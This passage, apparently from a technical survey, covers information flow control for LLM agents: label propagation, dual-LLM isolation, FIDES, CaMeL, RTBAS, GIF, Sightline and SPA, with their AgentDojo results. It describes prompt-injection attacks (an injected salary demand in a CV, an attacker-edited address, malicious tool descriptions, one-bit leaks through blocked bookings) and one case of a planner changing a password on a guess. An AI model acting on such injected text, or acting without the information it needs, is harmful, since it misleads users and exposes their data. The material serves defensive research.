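| 6 | The lunch request | untrusted, {Ana} | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

File 1 rules out the web search, the email to Dee and the booking. File 2 rules out the email to Chen, and the web page rules out the email to Ben. By the last step, the assistant can only show Ana a draft. The lunch invitation contains nothing from the files, the page or the diary, but the system blocks it because the model had all of them in its context when it wrote the invitation.

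Ana could start a new conversation for the lunch invitation, but that wouldn't help with a task that needs some of the earlier material, such as telling Chen what file 1 says about the budget.

### Labels on the weights

A model's output also depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The rule above leaves them out, which amounts to treating them as public and trusted. This is reasonable for confidentiality if the developer trained the model only on public text.

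If a company trains a model on its own documents, an output's label can't depend on the prompt alone. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, start from the fact that any part of the training data can affect the output. The weights and every output should therefore carry the join of the labels on all the training data. A model trained on Ana's two files could answer only Ana and Ben, even if the question had nothing to do with the files. There might be nobody who is allowed to read all of a company's documents, in which case a model trained on them couldn't answer anyone.

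Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data into security domains and let each domain influence only one part of the model, called an expert module. When someone uses the model, the system enables only the experts for domains that person may read, so the output carries only those experts' labels. In tests on large collections of text and code, the design had a performance overhead of 1.9 per cent. Because it allowed training on restricted data, it improved accuracy by 38 per cent on the text and by 44 to 62 per cent on the code.

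For an agent that sends messages, the system would have to choose the experts based on the recipient as well as the user. Ana may use the experts for both files, but if she wants to send the output to Chen, the system must switch off the expert for file 2.

Another solution is to leave restricted data out of training and supply it at query time, as Wutschitz and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023). The weights can then stay public, and each document enters the context with its own label. Ana's assistant works this way. Supplying data at query time also makes permissions easier to change. If Ben loses access to file 2, the system can stop retrieving it for him, whereas a model trained on the file would still contain what it had learned. But the documents' labels still contribute to the context label, so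 this approach does not prevent label creep.

Later work on access control inside models includes *Permissioned LLMs* by Jayaraman and colleagues (2025). *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up a model's weights is impractical because it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general abilities without making the model worse. Its method keeps one shared model and needs no further training. As the model answers, the method shifts its internal representations in a direction that corresponds to the user's permissions.

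The objection applies more strongly to dividing an existing model than to Tiwari and colleagues' design, which separates the domains from the start of training. Steering a shared model may well reduce how often it reveals restricted material, but it does not justify a lower label, because the weights that produce the answer still depend on everyone's data.

### A one-bit test for finer labels

Many inputs have little effect on a particular output, so several methods try to find the inputs that mattered and join only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to find them: estimating how much information the output carries about each input, removing or changing inputs to see how the output changes, and studying the model's internal workings.

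All three raise the question of whether a low measured influence justifies a lower label, since a small flow can still carry an important secret. Ana's request for a meeting room is a convenient test, because Chen can learn from the room's size whether the client signed the contract, which is one bit from file 2. A method passes if what Chen sees on the calendar does not depend on that bit.

The conservative rule passes. Both bookings get the readers {Ana, Ben}, so the system blocks either one.

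### Permissive analysis

Siddiqui and others proposed one of the earlier methods in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for the subset of messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from that subset alone. The new reply is about as useful as the original but can have a more permissive label. Suppose Ana asks when the last train leaves, and the context contains file 2 and a public timetable. The model gives the same answer from the timetable alone, so the system uses that answer without adding file 2's label.

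If the system only measured the influence of file 2 and kept the original reply, an error in the measurement could release something from the file. A new reply generated without file 2 cannot quote or paraphrase it.

This also handles duplicates correctly. Suppose a public press release announces the contract too. The system can generate the answer from the press release alone and label it public. A method that kept the original reply and tested sources by removing them one at a time might wrongly treat both file 2 and the press release as irrelevant, because removing either one alone would not change the reply.

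The method still fails the one-bit test if the model books the small room whenever it has no information about a contract:

| | Client signed | Client did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with file 2 | large room | small room |
| Choice without file 2 | small room | small room |
| Does the analysis keep file 2? | yes | no |
| Readers of the booking | Ana, Ben | anyone |
| What Chen sees | no booking | small room |

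When the client has not signed, removing file 2 makes no difference, so the booking gets a public label and appears on the calendar. When the client has signed, the system keeps the restriction and blocks the booking, so Chen can tell whether the client has signed.

A label that depends on a secret can reveal it, and Fenton's program leaked in much the same way. Termination-insensitive noninterference would allow this leak if a blocked booking counts as a run that never finishes. With four possible labels, each choice of inputs reveals at most two bits, but an agent may make many. The system could avoid the leak by deciding which inputs to use before any component has read the restricted data.

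The amount of computation is another problem. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simple version tries every subset of the documents, so each extra document doubles the number. A faster version groups the documents by label, but with four to six levels it still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls. The paper also notes that the method labels only the model's reply. It has no rule for passing labels through tool calls and doesn't check the label against a policy.

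### RTBAS

Zhong and colleagues developed RTBAS to make this kind of selection cheap enough for an agent that calls tools. It divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label, and works as follows:

1. A screener reads the whole conversation and selects the regions relevant to the next step.
2. The system joins the labels of these regions. Call the result L.
3. The system masks every region whose label may not flow to L.
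4. The model generates the next tool call from what remains, and the call gets label L.
5. If the tool's policy does not accept L, the system asks the user to confirm the call.
6. The tool's result gets the join of L and the tool's own label.

This would solve the problem with Ana's lunch invitation. If the screener selects only her request, L is trusted and public. The system masks the files, the web page and the diary, and the invitation can go to Dee.

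Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model that reads the conversation with the regions marked and lists the relevant ones. The second drafts the next step, then uses a small open model to calculate attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the draft depends on each region. A trained classifier uses these scores to select regions. Because the scores come from the open model, the second screener can work with a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible.

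They claim that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. If the screener overlooks a restricted region, the system masks that region, so the agent may do the task badly but cannot copy its text. This is an advantage over measuring influence without masking.

The claim does not cover information revealed by the screener's choice of files. In the room test, Ana's request names file 2, so a good screener would select it whether or not the client had signed. The system would ask Ana to confirm either booking, and Chen would learn nothing from the choice. But suppose Ana only asks for a room on Friday, and file 2 mentions that the meeting needs the large room only if the client has signed. If the client has not signed, the file is irrelevant, so the system masks it and books the usual room without asking. If the client has signed, the file is relevant, and the booking has to wait for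 Ana to confirm it. Chen can then tell from the delay that the client has signed, even if the screener makes no mistakes.

Integrity has the same weakness. The screener reads the untrusted web page before the system masks it, so injected text could influence which other regions the screener selects. If the system then masked the page, the resulting call would count as trusted even though the page had helped decide what the model saw.

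Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 629 combinations of tasks and attacks. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one further case, the possible injection was in text labelled as the user's own, so the system did not track it. Compared with no defence, task completion under attack fell by less than 1 per cent with the language-model screener and by 3 per cent with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10 per cent with the language-model screener and by 7.4 per cent with the attention screener. In these tests, the system skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, who might have approved some of them.

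The messaging tasks were much harder, and the agent completed only 22 per cent of them with the language-model screener and 33 per cent with the attention screener. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on a website's content, so the untrusted region is relevant and better screening cannot remove its label.

A second test used 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks that Zhong and colleagues wrote themselves.

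| Method | Asked for confirmation unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 30% | 0% |
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0% | 51% |
| Language-model screener | 8% | 11% |
| Attention screener | 16% | 11% |

When a screener should have asked but didn't, the system masked private data that the task needed, so the result was usually a failed task rather than a leak.

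The attention screener's labels were less precise than these figures suggest. It gave a tool call exactly the right set of private-data categories about 57 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as assuming that every call leaks everything in the context would achieve. The language-model screener got 70 per cent right. Zhong and colleagues also trained the attention classifier on 40 cases from AgentDojo, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks than on that benchmark. Both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

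### GIF

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) measures influence inside the model. Štorek and colleagues choose a span of the input, such as a sentence, and add a small amount of random noise to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They leave everything else unchanged and measure how much the probabilities of the next token shift. The flow is the mutual information between the noise and the next token, which is how much seeing the token reveals about the noise.

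Calculating this exactly would take too long, so GIF uses a simpler formula:

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here τ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state responds to a small change in the span, and W converts that state into a logit for each possible next token. F converts changes in the logits into changes in probability, and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. Computing the score this way is still slow for a large model, so the system estimates the sum of M's diagonal entries, which is an upper bound on the score.

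The main theorem states that GIF is locally sound:

true flow ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. Lean has checked the proof. But the theorem concerns very small changes to the embedding, and replacing "signed" with "not signed" in file 2 is a larger change. So a low score doesn't prove that the output would be the same if the secret were different.

To illustrate the problem, suppose Ana's assistant can answer only "large" or "small", the client is equally likely to have signed or not, and the assistant gives the right answer with probability p. GIF's matrix F then makes M proportional to p(1 − p).

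| Probability of the right answer | What the answer reveals about the secret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 bits | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 bits | 0.001 |

As the assistant becomes more reliable, its answer reveals almost the whole bit, but GIF's measure of influence falls to about a ninetieth of its value in the first row if the answer scores stay equally sensitive to the file. The measure is therefore smallest when the answer reveals the most. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that the same is true of gradient measures, and find that such confident outputs are common. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, other tokens had less than 1 per cent of the probability in total.

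A threshold on GIF's score would therefore be a poor way to lower confidentiality labels, and Štorek and colleagues do not use one in their full system. GIF ranks the restricted or untrusted spans by their influence on a proposed action. The system highlights the top one to three, and a language model decides whether to allow the action. The theorem does not cover this decision, and the model may never receive the span that mattered. In the room test, file 2 could rank low because the assistant was certain.

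GIF is more convincing as a way to find evidence of attacks. In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected text, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to the rest of the context. These bits measure how visible the noise is in the output, so they are not directly comparable with the one bit in Ana's secret.

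Štorek and colleagues tested the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen run with a violation above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The test used the benchmarks' own markings of which tokens were private or injected. The ranges depend on how many of the top-ranked tokens the test counted.

| Benchmark | Type of violation | GIF | Attention method from RTBAS |
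|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | prompt injection | 0.75–0.91 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB | prompt injection through MCP tools | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM | privacy leaks in web tasks | 0.64–0.75 | 0.54–0.57 |

The results for privacy are clearly weaker than those for prompt injection. Private data often has to influence an action, as when an agent uses an address to order a delivery, so strong influence alone is a poor sign of a leak.

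With three spans highlighted by GIF, Qwen 3 8B as the deciding model matched GPT-5.5 with the full record on the two prompt-injection benchmarks, at less than one eightieth of the cost. GIF can also calculate the scores with a different model from the one that runs the agent. When Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse runs by one with 120 billion, detection hardly changed.

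### Labels with a known error rate

Xu and colleagues accept that finer labels will sometimes be wrong and try to control how often. Their tool, Sightline, is for programs that fill placeholders in a prompt with data and send the prompt to a model. Sightline uses attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. They prove that a small change in a placeholder can affect the output only along a path of attention. A placeholder with no such path would therefore have no local influence, but in practice models attend at least a little to every placeholder, and even a little attention may be enough to decide the answer. A model may also attend closely to text that it does not use.

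Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the output used a placeholder. The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate, such as missing 1 per cent of real flows, and Sightline uses further examples to set its threshold. Xu and colleagues tested it with four models on prompts from 2,103 groups of related software projects that were not in its training data. With the acceptable error rate set at 1 per cent, it missed about 1 per cent of real flows and removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary flows.

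The possible gain is limited, because only 12 to 14 per cent of the placeholders in these programs had no effect on the output. Removing about half of them would keep roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the input labels off the output. The gain may be larger for agents, which gather a lot of material that later steps do not need. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the labels that came from unused inputs, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

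Sightline does better than other measures on the kinds of one-bit secret that they handle poorly. When the same information appeared twice in a prompt, Sightline's AUROC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for removing one item at a time. On the most confident outputs, it scored 19 to 34 points higher than a measure based on Fisher information, the quantity that GIF is based on.

It still cannot guarantee that Ana's secret is safe. The 1 per cent error rate is an average over prompts like those used to set the threshold, and a miss on file 2 would make the booking public. An attacker who can write part of the context need not use typical prompts and could try many wordings to find one whose influence Sightline misses. The error rate would not limit how often that wording worked.

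## Keeping restricted data out of the planning model

RTBAS, GIF and Sightline start with restricted data in the agent's conversation and try to work out which parts matter. An agent can avoid having to do this by never passing the data to the model that plans its actions. The context label covers only the data in that model's context, so data kept outside it cannot raise the label.

This is possible because an assistant can often pass data on without reading it. To forward a file to Ben, it needs to know which file to send and where, but not what the file says.

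### Willison's two models

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It has three parts:

- **The privileged model** receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads content from outside.
- **The quarantined model** reads outside content and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time.
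- **The controller** is ordinary software. It runs the tool calls, stores the results as named variables and passes data to the quarantined model.

Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the model only the name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text of the email into a prompt for the quarantined model.
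3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary before showing the reply to Ana.

An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. Willison allowed the quarantined model to send an answer directly to the privileged model only if the controller could verify that the answer was one of a fixed set of categories.

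Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Ana still reads the summary, so an attacker could use injected text to try to persuade her to paste private data into the attacker's website.

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another flaw in the pattern. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and it is adapted here to Ana. She asks the assistant to send Ben a document and says that his address is in the meeting notes. An attacker has edited the notes, so the quarantined model reads them and returns the attacker's address. The privileged model never reads the notes, but it follows a correct plan with the wrong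 address and sends the document to the attacker.

### How FIDES passes on hidden data

FIDES, the planner by Costa and colleagues, adds labels to Willison's pattern and hides less data. If a piece of data has label L and the context has label C, FIDES hides the data only when L ⊑ C is false, meaning that showing it would raise the context label.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise both files and the web page, then email the summary to Ben. Her request is trusted and anyone may read it, so the context starts with the lowest label.

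1. The planner calls the tools that read the two files and the page. All three results have more restrictive labels than the context, so FIDES stores each in a variable with its label and adds only the variable names to the conversation.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the three variables. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of the three inputs.
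3. The planner calls the email tool, with Ben as the recipient and the name of the summary variable as the body.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the summary, keeps the summary's label and checks the call against the policy.

The parts of the email call now have different labels:

| Part of the call | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send an email | trusted | anyone |
| Recipient: Ben | trusted | anyone |
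| Body: the summary | untrusted | Ana, Ben |

In a basic planner, the decision to send the email, the recipient and the body would all be untrusted, because the model would have read the web page before writing the call. With FIDES, a policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. The email can then go to Ben, who is also a permitted reader. The page had no influence on whether the assistant sent the email or to whom, but it could still affect the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

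FIDES can hide individual fields of a result. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to find the chat channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES hides the channel names and the text of the messages, but not the length of each list of messages. The planner counts the messages and adds Alice to a channel whose name it has never read. Hidden data can still affect the plan, because anyone who can post messages can change the counts, and therefore the choice of channel, while the context remains labelled trusted.

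### Yes/no answers and free text

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden data. FIDES has a tool that shows the planner a variable's content, but using it raises the context label. To limit what it sees, the planner can first send the quarantined model a question with a schema for the answer, such as yes or no. The software that runs the quarantined model then uses constrained decoding to block any output that does not fit the schema.

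Costa and colleagues add the type of the answer to its label. They order types by how much information a value can carry, so that yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text. An answer with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits:

| Type of answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| one of three tasks | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| four-digit number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
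| free text | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

A policy can use the type to make exceptions. It might let the agent create a calendar event if the planner has read an untrusted yes/no answer, but not if the planner has read untrusted free text. This limited form of endorsement is reasonable against prompt injection because a "yes" cannot contain an instruction or the address of an attacker's server. A policy can also use the type to declassify information, by letting a yes/no answer about a secret file go to people who are not allowed to read the file.

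Declassification by type is riskier because even a yes/no answer can be important. A policy that released all such answers would let Chen learn whether the client signed the contract in file 2. Garby and colleagues object that someone examining a run cannot tell whether a released value was an intended exception or a leak.

The limit also applies only to individual answers. The join of yes/no and yes/no is still yes/no, so a context containing 14 such answers, enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, has the same type as a context containing one. A policy that relies on types therefore needs to limit the number of answers too.

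### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

Whether a planner can work without reading the data depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and a final response would solve it whatever the data contains. Let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data is d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

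⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

Otherwise, the task is data-dependent.

The task "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to Ben" is data-independent, because the planner can write the same calls for any three emails, using variable names in place of the text. The task "Check my three latest emails for a meeting request, and create a calendar event if there is one" is data-dependent, because the planner needs information about the emails to determine whether to create the event.

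FIDES can handle the meeting request as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and requires a yes/no answer.
3. The planner reads the answer. If it is no, the task is finished.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
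5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Only one bit of information from the emails reaches the planner. The last call succeeds only if the policy allows both an untrusted yes/no answer in the context and event details taken from an untrusted email.

Costa and colleagues classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo this way. About a fifth were data-dependent, but the share was 5 per cent for office tasks and over 40 per cent for banking and messaging.

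### CaMeL's program

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any outside data. For the task with Ben's address, the program might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Ben's email address", notes)
document = read_file("file 1")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted version of Python. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values the program used to compute others. Here, `address` depends on `notes`, so `address` counts as untrusted if outsiders can edit the notes.

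Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for `send_email` could require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. These policies fix the flaw in Willison's original pattern. If an attacker had replaced Ben's address in the notes, the program would still try to send file 1 there, but the policy would block the call or require Ana to approve the address.

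A CaMeL program can contain branches and loops, so it can handle a meeting request if the privileged model's plan covers one. But the model can't revise its plan after an unexpected result. Kolluri and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, whose planner can read a variable and revise its plan, although reading the variable raises the context label.

Writing the program in advance has other drawbacks. The privileged model must write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers therefore need to add the exact output format to each tool's description, which other agents can work out from the output. CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on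 the median task. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests and start accepting everything.

One advantage is privacy from the company that runs the privileged model, because that model receives only the user's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on Ana's own computer could do it. No model elsewhere would then read her files.

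Garby and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need a fixed split between two models. In LLMbda, a program can copy the current conversation, let the model read a web page in the copy, then discard the copy and keep only the answer. The answer keeps the page's label, but the original conversation doesn't take on that label. The developer can choose where to isolate data in each program.

### Results on AgentDojo

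Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that shows its model everything. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when there were no attacks, averaged over five runs with OpenAI's o1 model. "Checks" means the system enforced its label policies.

| Tasks | Data-dependent | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
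| Travel | 10% | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 44% | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Messaging | 43% | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

With checks on, FIDES completed on average 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner, and 8 points more with GPT-4o. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where hiding data brought little benefit because the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. The models also sometimes used the variables incorrectly.

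FIDES with checks had a completion rate 23 points lower than a basic planner without checks when using o1, and 34 points lower when using GPT-4o. With o1, hiding data without enforcing any policy lowered the rate by only about 6 points, so most of the loss came from the checks.

Costa and colleagues tested security using GPT-4o and attacks that told the agent to make particular tool calls. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could still read an untrusted variable and follow the instructions in it. With checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either planner, but they excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as making the agent recommend a particular hotel.

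The tests were favourable to FIDES in two ways. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so FIDES never faced a missing label. Their policies also ignored the integrity labels on arguments. If the planner decided in a trusted context to make a payment, the policy would allow it even if the account number came from an attacker's invoice. FIDES can check the account number's label too, but this would block more legitimate payments. The tests also left out constrained decoding, so they do not measure how effective typed answers are.

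Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but the share of tasks it completes depends greatly on whether its policies are on. Garby and colleagues found that turning them on cut that share by about half on the banking tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, summarising the published results for FIDES and CaMeL, put the loss from such defences at up to 30 per cent.

### Planning for fewer approvals

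Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to agents with label checks. In practice, many agents without label checks ask a person to approve every consequential action, such as deleting a file. Benchmarks usually let these agents act without approval, but count a task as failed if a label check blocks an action. An agent with label checks could ask for approval only when a check fails.

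They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 counts only the tasks that the agent completes entirely by itself. TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals, so it measures ability alone.

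The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and enforces the same policies. Unlike the planner in FIDES, its planner can see the policies and the current context label, so it can look for a plan that will pass the checks. Before reading an untrusted variable, the planner is supposed to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. This discourages it from reading data it could have passed on unread.

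Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each later action. Suppose an untrusted email contains ten jobs that Ana wants done, each requiring a consequential tool call. Ana has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email without endorsement, but if she endorses it first, its text counts as trusted and the agent can do the jobs without asking again. When the agent only needs to read the email to answer a question, it can skip the endorsement.

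On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents completed the following shares of tasks without any approval:

| Agent | TCR@0 |
|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7 per cent).

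Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, whereas 15 to 61 per cent of attacks diverted the basic agent from its task, depending on the model and the website. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Both tasks are data-independent, so the agent never had to read untrusted text.

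The number of approvals is an imperfect measure of the work left to people. Endorsing a long email counts the same as approving one payment, although checking the email properly may take longer. Endorsing an email by mistake can also do more damage, because the agent may then carry out every instruction in it. The results assume that people approve the right actions. The section on release decisions covers who should make such decisions.

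### Checking the plan before it runs

FIDES and CaMeL check each call just before making it, so an agent may have done part of a task when a check stops it. SPA, by Girrens and Wang, checks the whole plan before calling any tool. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, using six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping.

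SPA's checker goes through the plan in order and works out the label of every result. The tools haven't run yet, so it joins the label the developer declared for each tool's output with the labels of the inputs. For a branch, it checks both alternatives and adds the condition's label to every step in them. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA rejects the plan without running any of it. Otherwise, a simple interpreter runs the steps unchanged.

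SPA does not let the planner revise a rejected plan, because Girrens and Wang worry that the planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an advance check to CaMeL and does allow revision. When a plan fails, the checker finds a sequence of steps that would break the policy and sends a description of it to the planner, which tries to repair the plan.

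In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL would detect the omission only at the end of a possibly long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it before the investigation starts, so the planner can add the step. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, such as the agent closing every incident ticket it opens. A policy that examines one call at a time cannot naturally express this requirement. CaMeL's run-time checks still enforce policies that depend on actual values or readers.

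Repairing a plan seems less dangerous here than Girrens and Wang fear, because the feedback comes from a plan that has not yet handled outside data. Repair is still safe only if the policies cover everything the designer cares about, since a planner that gets several attempts is more likely to find a gap in them.

### Results that survive until the next request

SPA also keeps results for later requests, which creates the risk of delayed attacks described earlier for an agent's notes. For each stored result, it keeps three things:

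- the value itself
- the value's label
- a description of its format and meaning, which the planner wrote when it requested the result.

Later planners receive only the description of a stored result. Suppose the assistant fetches an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday Ana asks it to pay "the invoice from yesterday". The description says that the result contains an invoice with an amount and an account number, but doesn't include either value. The planner writes a plan that retrieves both values and passes them to the payment tool. Retrieving them restores their untrusted label, so the checker rejects the payment if the tool requires trusted arguments.

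Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With the label checks off, only 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, because SPA's planner never reads a tool's output. Turning the checks on stopped those four too, but it also caused plans to be rejected in about 53 per cent of runs, which is the main reason the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The benchmark may understate how useful the checks are, because its attacks are mainly attempts to give the agent new instructions, which planning in advance already prevents. The checks also catch an altered account number in an otherwise correct plan, but such attacks have little effect on the results.

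To test the use of stored results, Girrens and Wang divided AgentDojo's tasks into series of two to five requests. When an earlier request had produced a needed result, later plans retrieved it 95 per cent of the time without checks and 90 per cent with them. The agent completed 65.9 per cent of tasks when the planner could see stored values and 62.5 per cent when it saw only descriptions, so hiding the values reduced task completion only slightly. The security benefit is less clear, because attacks succeeded in under 1 per cent of runs either way, and Girrens and Wang consider these attacks a weak test of delayed injection.

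SPA has an optional mode that also hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since a malicious tool could put instructions in its own description. The planner makes up the tools it needs, and another stage looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of the runs failed at this stage, so the mode isn't yet practical with the model used.

### When outside text has to choose the action

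None of these designs can fully handle a task in which untrusted text must determine what the agent does next. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner must read the file, but reading it makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks payments and changes to the account. Costa and colleagues count these blocked tasks as intended failures, because an attacker who could edit the file could otherwise control the account.

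A fixed list of possible actions helps when the designer can predict which requests the text will contain. The quarantined model might classify each email as a request to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward a message. An attacker who writes the email can then choose among these three actions but can't add another, such as making a payment. The list is safe only if the designer would accept the attacker choosing any action on it. Longer tasks give the attacker more control, because ten such choices in a row allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences.

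Some text that a system labels untrusted should have a more trusted label. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must find a password-reset link in the user's mailbox, and FIDES failed it because the planner could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that uses labels to return only links from trusted addresses. This would not help with a stranger's bug report, which may be useful because it contains information that nobody inside the company had.

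The planner may also guess when it can't read the relevant text. In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the transactions' amounts and dates but hid their descriptions. The planner decided that one large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without asking the quarantined model about the descriptions. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the agent had broken no policy, but it had acted without the information it needed.

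## Labels with owners

When a label blocks an email, the people involved may agree that it should still go out, but a reader set doesn't show whose agreement is needed. For example, the summary of Ana's two files has the reader set {Ana, Ben}, so the system won't send it to Chen, but the label doesn't show who excluded Chen.

Military systems did not need to record who set each label because a single authority set them all. In his doctoral thesis, *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, Myers (1999) points out that sensitivity levels express the concerns of one principal, typically the government. Web users share no such authority, and each cares mainly about their own data. The decentralised label model therefore records who set each restriction. Myers and Liskov introduced the model in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997) and refined it in a 2000 paper,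 which the definitions below follow.

### Policies, owners and readers

A label is a set of policies. Each policy consists of an owner, which is the principal that set the restriction, and the readers whom the owner permits:

{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}

Here o1 permits r1 and r2, while o2 permits r2 and r3. A reader needs permission from every policy, so only r2 can read the data. A principal that owns no policy in the label places no restriction on the data, and data with the empty label {} is public. One principal may own several policies, and the system enforces each separately.

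Owners who want to read their own data list themselves as readers, as in {Bob: Bob}. In Myers's thesis, an owner always counts as a reader.

Readers have no control over the data. In a 1997 example from Myers and Liskov, a bank's customer labels an account {customer: bank, customer}. The bank can read the account but can't let anyone else read it. A deposit also changes the bank's total assets, which have the label {bank: bank}. A small program that acts for both the customer and the bank updates this total.

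### Acting for another principal

A principal p acts for a principal q, written p ≽ q, when p holds all of q's powers. Every principal acts for itself, and the relation is transitive.

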